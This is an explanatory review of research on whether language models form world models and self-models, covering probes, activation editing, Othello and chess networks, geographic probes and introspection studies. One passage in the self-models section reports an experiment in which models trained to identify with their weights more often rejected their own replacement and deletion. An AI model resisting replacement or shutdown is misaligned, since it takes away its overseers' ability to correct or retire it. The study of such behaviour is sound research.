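# World models and self-models in language models: what the evidence shows and how robust they are

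## What world models and self-models are, and what counts as evidence

In AI research, a *world model* is an internal representation that a neural network uses to produce its outputs and whose structure matches that of some domain, such as a board game or a city's streets. A *self-model* is an internal representation of the network's own knowledge, behaviour, character or current state, used in the same way. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting text, and nobody builds either kind of model into them. Experiments are needed to find out whether they form world models and self-models anyway, and how well these hold up when circumstances change.

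Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out actions before taking them. The rival view is that language models have only a bag of heuristics, meaning many disconnected rules of thumb that work in familiar cases but do not form a consistent whole. Neural networks do learn such rules. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network for classifying skin lesions that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because photographs with rulers in its training set more often showed malignant lesions.

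### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the example of "The cat sat on the", after which a well-trained model should give "mat" a much higher probability than "aardvark". To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the network's weights, its stored numerical settings, to make that token more probable next time. Developers then usually train the model further to make it a useful assistant.

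To get from a prompt to a prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called its *activations*. These change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token has a vector (a long list of numbers), called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector for "sat" initially encodes only that word. One layer might add that the preceding word was "cat", and a later layer might add that the cat did the sitting.

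Researchers read activations with a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from them. To find out whether a network encodes grammatical number, they collect activations from many sentences, label each one singular or plural, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could mislead. If a network reads the moves of a board game, its activations might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules during its own training and compute the board position itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, often no more than a weighted sum of the activations.

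Researchers can go further with an *intervention*, in which they edit the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If an edit from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely, the network was using that representation. One common edit adds a *steering vector*, a direction in the space of activations that strengthens or weakens a concept. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which the vector that changed a model's prediction from "Poland" to "Warsaw" also changed it from "China" to "Beijing", though adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. A failed edit is weak evidence that a representation is missing, since many layers write to the residual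 stream and an effective edit may have to change several of them.

Both methods are complicated by *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A vector of 1,600 numbers can hold at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that uses more must let some overlap. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found 4,516 directions for street intersections in a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averaged 48.1 degrees. At that angle, a signal for one intersection also registers along the neighbour's direction at about two-thirds of its strength. The correct intersection normally still has the strongest signal, but if that signal is weak, noise can make the wrong one stronger.

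### When a representation is a world model

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that "world model" has no precise definition, and in reinforcement learning it often means a component that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. (A *state* is everything about a situation that determines what can happen next, such as a board position.) Mitchell describes a scale of models from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as the example. At the bottom is a lookup table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which can show which planet is closest to the Sun, and then an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, which can show where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can help answer how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

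The step from table to map matters most here. Suppose a small town's streets form a grid of 25 intersections joined by 40 stretches of road. One navigation program stores a table with the correct first turn for each of the 600 pairs of start and destination. Another stores the intersections and the roads between them, and searches for a route. The two can give identical directions. If the council closes a road, deleting that road from the map corrects every route at once, but every table entry that relied on it is now wrong, and nothing in the table marks which entries those are.

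Accurate output, then, cannot establish that a system has a map. Loose decoding cannot either, because a patient analyst could reconstruct much of the street plan from the 600 entries although the program itself never does so. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the first point with tic-tac-toe, where a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board perfectly, and offer a stricter definition. Let *w* be a state of the world, α(*w*) the data the network receives, and *f*₁ the part of the network that turns the data into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions *g* and φ such that

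*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

The right side is a simplified description of the world, and the left side is the same description as a probe *g* recovers it from the activations. For a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, *w* is the real living room, α(*w*) is the camera's view of it, and φ(*w*) is the robot's position on a floor plan. The functions have to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated *g* could construct the floor plan on its own.

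This alone means little more than "decodable", so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could recover it from the raw input. City locations that a probe finds in a network may not qualify, because counts of which words occur near one another already contain a rough picture of geography. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could recover it from the output, which rules out, for instance, finding sentiment inside a network whose task is to label sentiment.

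A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network produces. The standard example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so the model was causal but not complete. A world model may also be *local*, meaning valid for only some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local world models. If they are right, a representation that disappears outside a domain may never have extended beyond it.

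Philosophers of mind have arrived at a similar pair of demands. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from structural correspondence. This is a mapping *f* from internal items to things in the world, such that a relation *V* holds between two internal items exactly when a relation *H* holds between the things they map to, or *V*(*a*, *b*) ↔ *H*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)). Such correspondences are very common. Under some mapping, even the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the towns and rivers of India. The colonial Survey of India's achievement was to produce a correspondence that people could use.

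The second condition is exploitation. The system's processing must respond systematically to the internal relation, the external relation must matter to its task, and the correspondence between them must help explain its success. Shea's main example is the rat hippocampus, where certain cells each fire at a particular place and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When the rat is at rest, these cells fire in sequences that match routes it is about to take, and it seems to choose a short route by choosing a short sequence. The rat thus exploits the correspondence between co-activation and distance. The table of 600 turns fails this condition because the program fetches each entry separately and never responds to relations between entries.

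Williams divides exploitation into two easily confused questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the system responds to the internal differences that match something outside it. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and those differences might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The second, success relevance, is whether the match affects how well the system performs. Distances in a frog's neural activity could by chance mirror distances among remote asteroids, but even if the frog's brain responded to those distances, the asteroids would have no bearing on how well it catches flies. Success relevance is the harder question for language models. Their activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between colours, but the match that helps them may be with how people use colour words. An ordinary intervention tests causal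 sensitivity, while showing success relevance requires evidence that performance rises and falls with the accuracy of the match.

The strict sense is the useful one because only a structure that the network actually uses lets us predict what will happen when a road closes. But both conditions come in degrees. Li and colleagues think many networks might combine a world model with assorted heuristics. Beckmann and colleagues would stop asking whether a network "has" a world model and instead study its separate capacities to represent a domain, keep track of its place there and act on the result.

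### Self-models

Likewise, a self-model must match the facts about the language model, and the language model must use it. A chatbot that names the company that made it may only be repeating a sentence from its training data. What counts as a match depends on what is being modeled.

A model's self-model could represent what it *knows*, such as whether it can recall a certain footballer's birthplace, and the model could use this to decide whether to answer. Researchers can check this by asking about footballers. It could represent how the model *behaves*, such as which of two options it would pick in a situation it has not yet encountered, and researchers can check this by putting the model in that situation. It could represent the *character* the model plays, including its traits and identity, which researchers can observe over many conversations. Or it could represent what is *happening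 in the model's activations now*, such as that the concept of the ocean is unusually active. Researchers can check a claim about current activations only by examining the activations.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things a model's "I" could refer to: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Deleting a weight file ends the self if "I" means the weights, but may leave it untouched if "I" means the goal. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on statements of identity that contained no wishes or value judgements. Models trained to identify with their weights then rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, while their resistance to other changes moved by no more than 12 points. A self-description can evidently affect a model's choices, but the experiment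 recorded only choices, so it doesn't show what representation produced the effect.

How a model gets its information about itself is a separate question. A model has *privileged access* if it is better able to know about itself than an outsider who sees the same inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which a person can notice without watching their own behaviour. A model without privileged access might still have an accurate self-model because it learned about itself from published descriptions.

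Researchers disagree on whether introspection requires privileged access to one's own states. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" notion that drops the traditional requirement of immediate access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition, that the process must be more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models, so a correct answer could rest on clues in the text that anyone can read.

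Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four criteria for a model's reports about its current states. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a change in the state would change the report. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that infers its state from text it has already written. Finally, the report must draw on a representation of the state itself, something like "a thought about love", and not merely turn the state into words. Lindsey tests grounding with *concept injection*, by adding a steering vector and then asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. This provides a known right answer to check the report against, which most self-reports lack.

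### Three kinds of fragility

Many findings about world models and self-models fail under small changes. These findings are usually all called "fragile", but the word covers three different faults. Suppose a delivery firm trains a language model on routes through a harbour town, and researchers train a probe to read the van's position from the model's activations.

In a *failure of the readout*, the probe stops working when conditions change, but that alone doesn't show whether the representation has changed. The researchers trained their probe on English directions and now test it on German ones. The van is in Quay Street and the probe gives Mill Lane, yet the model still gives perfect directions. The probe is wrong because the model encodes positions slightly differently in German text.

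In a *failure of the representation*, the internal representation is wrong, incomplete or inconsistent. The model was trained on few routes through a new part of town, so routes there are *out of distribution* (unlike most of its training data). It has merged Quay Street and Mill Lane into a single place, which a better probe would not fix.

In a *failure of use*, the model has an accurate representation but does not use it reliably. For example, the activations correctly encode that the van is in Quay Street, but when asked where the van is after a long exchange about the weather, the model writes "Mill Lane", the street that appeared most often in training.

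All three cases end with "Mill Lane", so the answer alone does not identify the fault. An error from a probe may come from the probe itself or from the representation, while an error in the model's writing may come from the representation or from how the model uses it. Having both measurements helps. If the probe is wrong but the model's directions are correct, the fault is probably in the probe. If the probe is correct but the directions are wrong, the fault is probably in how the model uses the representation, provided that an intervention has shown that the model normally relies on what the probe reads. If both are wrong, a faulty representation is the obvious explanation, but a broken probe combined with a failure of use would give the same results.

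Language models sometimes fail to use structure they have encoded. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a sequence of words produced by a random walk over a hidden layout, such as a grid, with an arbitrary word assigned to each position. As the walk went on, the models' activations for the words came to mirror the layout. When the walk was in the model's own partial reply, the models continued it with a valid neighbouring word. When it was in the user's message and the models had to answer afterwards, they often failed to do so, although their activations mirrored the layout about equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if a model encodes it but doesn't use it for the task, and *deployable* if it plays a causal role in the response.

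A second experiment is harder to classify. The models had to infer a rule, such as "two steps down the grid", from examples and apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid their accuracy was about 40%, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt spelled out the coordinates, so those models could learn the rule. The activations mirrored the grid less faithfully in the examples than they had during the walk, so the representation may be part of the problem.

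Later work has already reversed one well-known conclusion because of the same ambiguity. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) took the Manhattan taxi model's errors as signs of an incoherent street map. Beckmann and colleagues then found an accurate map inside the model and traced the errors largely to the model losing track of its location. Each kind of evidence has similar limitations.

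| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations with a probe | That the activations contain some information | That the network uses it; if the probe fails, that the information is gone |
| Editing activations | That the output depends on a representation | That the representation is accurate everywhere, or that its match with the world explains success |
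| Testing behaviour | Where the model succeeds and fails | Whether an error comes from the representation or from its use |
| Retraining on new tasks | Which structure the model carries over to a new problem | That structure it does not carry over was never there |
| Asking models about themselves | Whether their reports fit facts that researchers can check | Privileged access, unless an outsider with the same information does worse |
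| Theory | What a network must represent if certain assumptions hold | That a particular network meets the assumptions |

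## Models trained on board games

Researchers can compute the exact state of a board game after every move, which they cannot do for the world described in ordinary text. A short program can replay a game and list what is on each square, and researchers can check any probe's output against that list. Game transcripts contain only moves, so if a network trained on them represents the board, it must have derived the board from the moves.

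### Othello from a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs, black for one player and white for the other, on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away in several directions. A transcript such as "E3, D3, C5" lists the squares played but not the disc colours or the flips.

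In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of Othello games. It has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the tokens indicates that B4 and C4 are neighbours. The main training set consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network learned which moves are legal, not which are good. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

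Othello has far too many possible games for the network to memorise. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Both points count against seeing the network as a "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical machine that imitates intelligence by looking up answers in a huge table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Blockhead to describe the sceptical view of language models. However, a network without such a table might still not represent the board, because it could rely on shallow regularities in the order of moves.

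To test whether the model represented the board internally, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, performed poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for the same probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reached an error rate of 1.7%.

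Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, was not impressed by this result at first, because a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to have computed the board itself. Results from the untrained network partly address this objection. Its activations also carry some information about the moves, but nonlinear probes trained on them still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so training had changed something. However, training might only have made the list of moves easier to decode.

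Li and colleagues got better evidence by editing the network's activations. They took a partly played game, chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different reading for that square. Later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated the edit at five successive layers. If the altered board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit, because the predictions still fitted the original board, and 0.12 with it.

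A second set of tests used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The edit reduced errors on these boards from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions could not have appeared in training, so the network could not have memorized what usually follows them. It must have used the edited square to determine which moves were legal.

### "Black" and "white", or "mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes was still unexplained. Many researchers expect networks to store features as directions in activation space, since the next layer can read a direction with a single weighted sum. Othello-GPT seemed to be an exception, a network that used its representation of the board but stored it nonlinearly.

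Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the Othello network also represents the board linearly. They found a neuron that responded when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This led them to label each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for the same kind of probe on the same network with "black" and "white".

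A little algebra explains the difference. For a square with a disc on it, let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. So *m* × *t* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t*, each as a direction. A linear probe for colour needs weights *a*, *b* and *k* such that *am* + *bt* + *k* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways of being black require

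*a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0,

and adding these gives *k* > 0. The two ways of being white require

*a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0,

and adding these gives *k* < 0. No weights can do both. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply *m* by *t*, which is why it could recover a colour that the network did not store as a direction.

The score of 75% also makes sense, because a probe would score about that if it identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, and these are easy to identify because their names have not yet appeared in the transcript.

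Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" is simpler for the network than labelling them black and white, because it has to predict moves for both players. A legal move for Black becomes a legal move for White if every disc changes colour, so with "mine" and "yours" one set of rules can serve both players. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and Nanda and colleagues also found some that did this only for one player's moves.

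They then edited the board by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors on average, slightly fewer than the earlier, more elaborate method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 without an edit. Li and colleagues had searched for any change to the activations that would produce the desired probe output, and such a search can find changes unlike anything the network normally computes. Adding a single direction at each layer is much less likely to do so.

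The linear probes of 2022 thus did poorly because the experimenters had trained them to read the board in terms that the network did not use, even though the network did represent the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Successful probes can mislead in the same way. The nonlinear probe read colours with over 98% accuracy, which could easily have led someone to conclude that the network stores colours.

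Researchers have no general way to know the right labels beforehand. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects, which depends on the square of the distance. If the network stores the squared distance, its representation is linear when the researcher looks for the squared distance but nonlinear when the researcher looks for the distance. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found a real example in Sudoku. Networks trained on Othello, chess and mazes had each seemed to have one feature per cell, as a person would naturally expect. The Sudoku network instead organised its representation around the game's constraints, which require each digit to appear once in every row, column and box.

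A failed linear probe therefore supports only a narrow conclusion, that no weighted sum of those activations yields that particular label.

### Chess, learned from human games

Othello-GPT learned from random games, which are not much like human writing. A second version, trained on about 110,000 championship games, did much worse. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and even nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9% of the squares. One possible conclusion was that clear world models form only when the training data are artificial.

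Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship set was too small, and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The input was the written record of the moves, one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of each square from 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six pieces in either colour) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. So a model can learn to represent the board from human games if there are enough of them.

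The edits were less precise in chess than in Othello. Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. Before the edit, only about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the network still moved that piece. Afterwards, up to 92% were legal. But deleting one pawn also blurred the network's representation of where other pawns were, and the results depended on which layer Karvonen edited. In the smaller network, single-layer edits succeeded 86% of the time at the best layer and 8% at the worst. Some of the remaining failures came from the editing method, because when Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each move, at least one strength produced a legal move in about 98% of cases.

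In an early example of an apparent breakdown, the larger chess network scored about 70% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from the normal starting position, but 17% when each game began with 20 random moves. The drop had a less obvious cause than strange positions corrupting the network's internal representation of the board.

Karvonen found that the network also estimates the players' skill, which helps it predict their moves. A probe for this estimate classified the players as weak in 99.4% of the games with random openings. Adding a steering vector for high skill raised the score from 17% to 43%, recovering about half of the drop. The network had apparently been predicting weak moves because the random openings looked like weak play. That is reasonable for a network trained on human games, so the low score need not mean that its representation of the board was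 faulty.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess networks trained on various datasets and with various methods, using move sequences chosen to provoke errors. All the networks frequently broke the rules. This is compatible with Karvonen's 99.8%, since a network can be nearly perfect on typical games and still fail in many positions that such games seldom reach. The paper also found that the boards decoded by linear probes had only a limited causal connection with the networks' predictions. Karvonen's edits show a stronger connection in two networks, but an accurate probe evidently does not guarantee a strong connection in other networks.

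### A board built from local rules

The evidence so far concerns whether the network represents the board and whether it uses that representation. In 2024 a group of student researchers asked how Othello-GPT computes the board state. Their best guess, as quoted by Mitchell, was that it uses "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board" rather than a compact procedure.

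A neuron in the second layer implements one of these rules. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule covers only those squares, so other neurons must handle the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

Suppose White has just played A4, so that Black is about to move and white discs are "yours". The four squares lie in a line running inwards from the edge of the board. Here are two possible boards:

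| | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First board, before White plays A4 | black | black | white |
| First board, after the move | white | white | white |
| Second board, before White plays A4 | white | black | black |
| Second board, after the move | white | black | black |
| What the rule promotes on both boards | white | white | white |

On the first board, the new disc on A4 and the old one on D4 trap two black discs. Both flip, and the rule is right about all three squares. On the second board, White's move is legal because it traps a black disc on A3 between A4 and A2. Nothing flips on the line from A4 to D4, because the nearest disc is already white. The rule still applies, since it depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but it is wrong about C4 and D4.

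Other rules then have to outweigh it. In such cases, the students found that the network took longer to settle the state of B4 and C4 but got it right in later layers. More generally, the represented state of a square often switched back and forth in the early layers, as one would expect if the network were adding together many unreliable rules.

The step from board to legal moves also looks local. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and neurons in three layers detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons by fitting a short decision tree, based on the state of the board, to each neuron. The trees accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

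Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what the trees imply. They switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, then compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the targeted pattern and 0.8% of cases with the other one. The neurons therefore matter for their own patterns, but the drop was this large in only a small minority of cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise the same legal moves. More than half the neurons in that layer also had no good short description. Local rules explain a large part of how Othello-GPT works, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

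The end of the game provides further evidence of shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had the legal moves right. From about move 30 onwards, the moves sometimes came first, increasingly often as the game went on. By then most of the board is full and a large share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. The network still used its representation of the board, because editing that representation in the second half of the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

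It does become less reliable, however. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. (The error rate of 0.01% is much lower because it counts only the top prediction and covers the whole game.)

Mitchell builds on the local rules to object that Othello-GPT's model of the board may be like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets quite well by adding circles to circles but was a poor tool for answering new questions. A world model should be abstract enough to adapt, for instance to Othello on a 10×10 board. Rules about particular squares, such as A4 and B4, are too specific for that.

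### Whether more networks or better probes answer the objection

Researchers have since repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When they matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, the models reached up to 99% accuracy. The features were also very similar across models, so the board representation is evidently not specific to one network. But all seven models learned from similar data and may have learned similar local rules, so their agreement does not resolve Mitchell's objection.

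Higher probe accuracy cannot distinguish a world model from a bag of rules, because a probe could also read the board perfectly from rules that always gave the right answer. Accuracy per square can also make a probe seem better at reading the whole board than it is. If a probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% of the time.

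*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained small transformers on mixtures of Othello-like games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in a second game almost as effectively as a probe trained on that second game. When two games differed only in the names of the squares, a single rotation turned the representation of one into that of the other. The networks seem to have learned a representation of the board that is to some degree separate from both the rules and the notation.

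This supports the main reply to Mitchell, which is that many local rules can jointly implement a board state. Whether that board state is a world model depends on what it matches and how the network uses it, while Mitchell's objection is about how the network computes it. Every computation consists of smaller steps, and a transformer's architecture limits which kind it can use. A person would update the board after each move, but a game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only eight sequential layers. It has to work out the current position from the whole list of moves at once, and a large set of rough rules that correct one another may be close to the best available method.

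This is more than a bag of rules because the rules all contribute to the same representation. Whichever rule determined that C4 is black, later layers read the state of C4 from the same direction in the residual stream, so editing one square corrects several predictions together.

The reply is right that Othello-GPT has an internal board whose structure matches the real one, and that it uses this board to predict moves. But Mitchell also asks for a representation of the rules of Othello that does not depend on particular squares, and there is little evidence of one. This matters for robustness because a board assembled from local rules can be wrong in one corner even when the rest is correct.

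### What would tell the two views apart

Probes can be accurate and edits can succeed whether a network tracks the board with a compact, general procedure or with a collection of local rules. To test which it uses, researchers could remove from the training data every game in which a disc on A4 flips discs on B4 and C4, but keep games in which the same thing happens elsewhere on the board. A network with a general procedure for flipping discs should handle the missing case correctly the first time it appears. If the network uses local rules, it should misread B4 and C4 and predict illegal moves that depend on them, but remain accurate on the rest of the board.

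The version of Othello-GPT trained without the C5 opening does not settle this. Games with the other three openings later use the same squares and patterns, so the network could still have learned every local rule.

Another test is whether the order of moves affects the network's predictions. Two transcripts can lead to the same position with the same player to move. If the predictions all depend on the network's internal representation of the board, they should be the same in both cases, but rules that respond directly to the list of moves could produce different ones. Cao and colleagues note that the network trained on championship games accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board, while the network trained on random games does not have this fault. Retraining Othello networks on new tasks also tests how much of their board representation they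 retain.

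## Place, plausibility and truth inside pretrained language models

Large language models learn from text about almost anything, and most of it has no known state to check a model against, as a board game does. Researchers have therefore looked for properties they can label separately, such as where a city is, whether an event could happen and whether a sentence is true.

### Maps of the world

In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark gave place names to Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. They used the same method to predict dates. The probes worked on names outside their training set. The result became a standard example of a world model in a system trained only on text.

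How much this evidence shows depends on how much a place's name reveals about its location. Someone who has never heard of Villanueva or Novosibirsk can still guess roughly where they are. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured this by predicting coordinates from short runs of letters in the names, without a language model. Spelling alone gave an *R*² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for) of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States.

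Garg calls such a score the *floor*, and the best score that the whole input allows the *ceiling*. What matters is how much of the gap between them a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.61 and a ceiling of 1, an *R*² of 0.80 recovers only about half of the gap. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recovered between 63% and 77% of the gap on the world and US datasets, so the activations contained much more than spelling. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33, and the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest. Many of those places have a borough or a number in their names, and the scores provide no evidence of a city map beyond that information.

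Geographic information might also come from the words that appear near place names. *Static word vectors*, an older technique, give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that, in these vectors, many ordinary words' similarity to a place name correlated with the place's latitude or longitude, by up to 0.45, although none of the words states a coordinate. This supports the doubt that Li and colleagues raised about whether such maps count as learned.

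*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out that longitude forms a loop. A linear probe for longitude puts places just east and just west of the 180th meridian at opposite ends of its scale, so even an excellent score would not show that the model represents the Earth as round.

Two older controls guard against other mistakes. In a *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, researchers give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that predicts these labels well must be memorising words, so its score on real labels deserves less trust. In the other control, used in the Othello experiments, researchers train the probe on an untrained network's activations, because information about the input words alone can be enough for a high score.

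Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only the text can reveal a problem even when the probe is simple and the network is trained. Chen and colleagues reported probes that identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2 Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg got 92% to 98% from the word sequences in the same conversations. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents its user.

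### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model represents the arrangement of objects in a described scene. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", covering 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but each sentence names its relation, so a probe that only detected words such as "above" would do equally well.

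A better test is whether the relations combine as they do in space. The direction for "diagonally above and to the right" should be roughly the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". In the full activations, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the actual direction was 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It rose to 0.99 when the researchers kept only the three dimensions that best captured the relations. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because vectors line up far more easily in three dimensions than in the residual stream's 3,072.

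Tehenan and colleagues also added the directions to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. They counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the intended word. This happened in all 100 trials each for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". However, the edit may have made the word "left" more likely without moving the object in any internal scene. The evidence would be more convincing if, after an edit that put the cup to the left of the table, the model also answered that the table was to the right of the cup.

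### What could happen

The category of an event is harder to tell from a single word. A sentence can describe someone chilling a drink with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) or with yesterday (inconceivable, because it makes no sense). In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took many pairs of sentences from each pair of categories, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences to get a direction. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

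The researchers found the directions with one set of sentences and tested them on three others. For example, they tested whether a direction based on violations of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, also worked for biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. They compared the directions with the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, which could also separate the categories because impossible events are rare in text. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability on every pair of categories tested, and they also beat random directions. Results were mixed in smaller models.

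In some sentence pairs, the nonsensical sentence contains the word that better fits the topic. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, while the same sentence with "traveler" is merely improbable, but "microscope" suits the topic better. Sentence probability systematically favoured the nonsensical sentence in such pairs, while the directions remained reliable.

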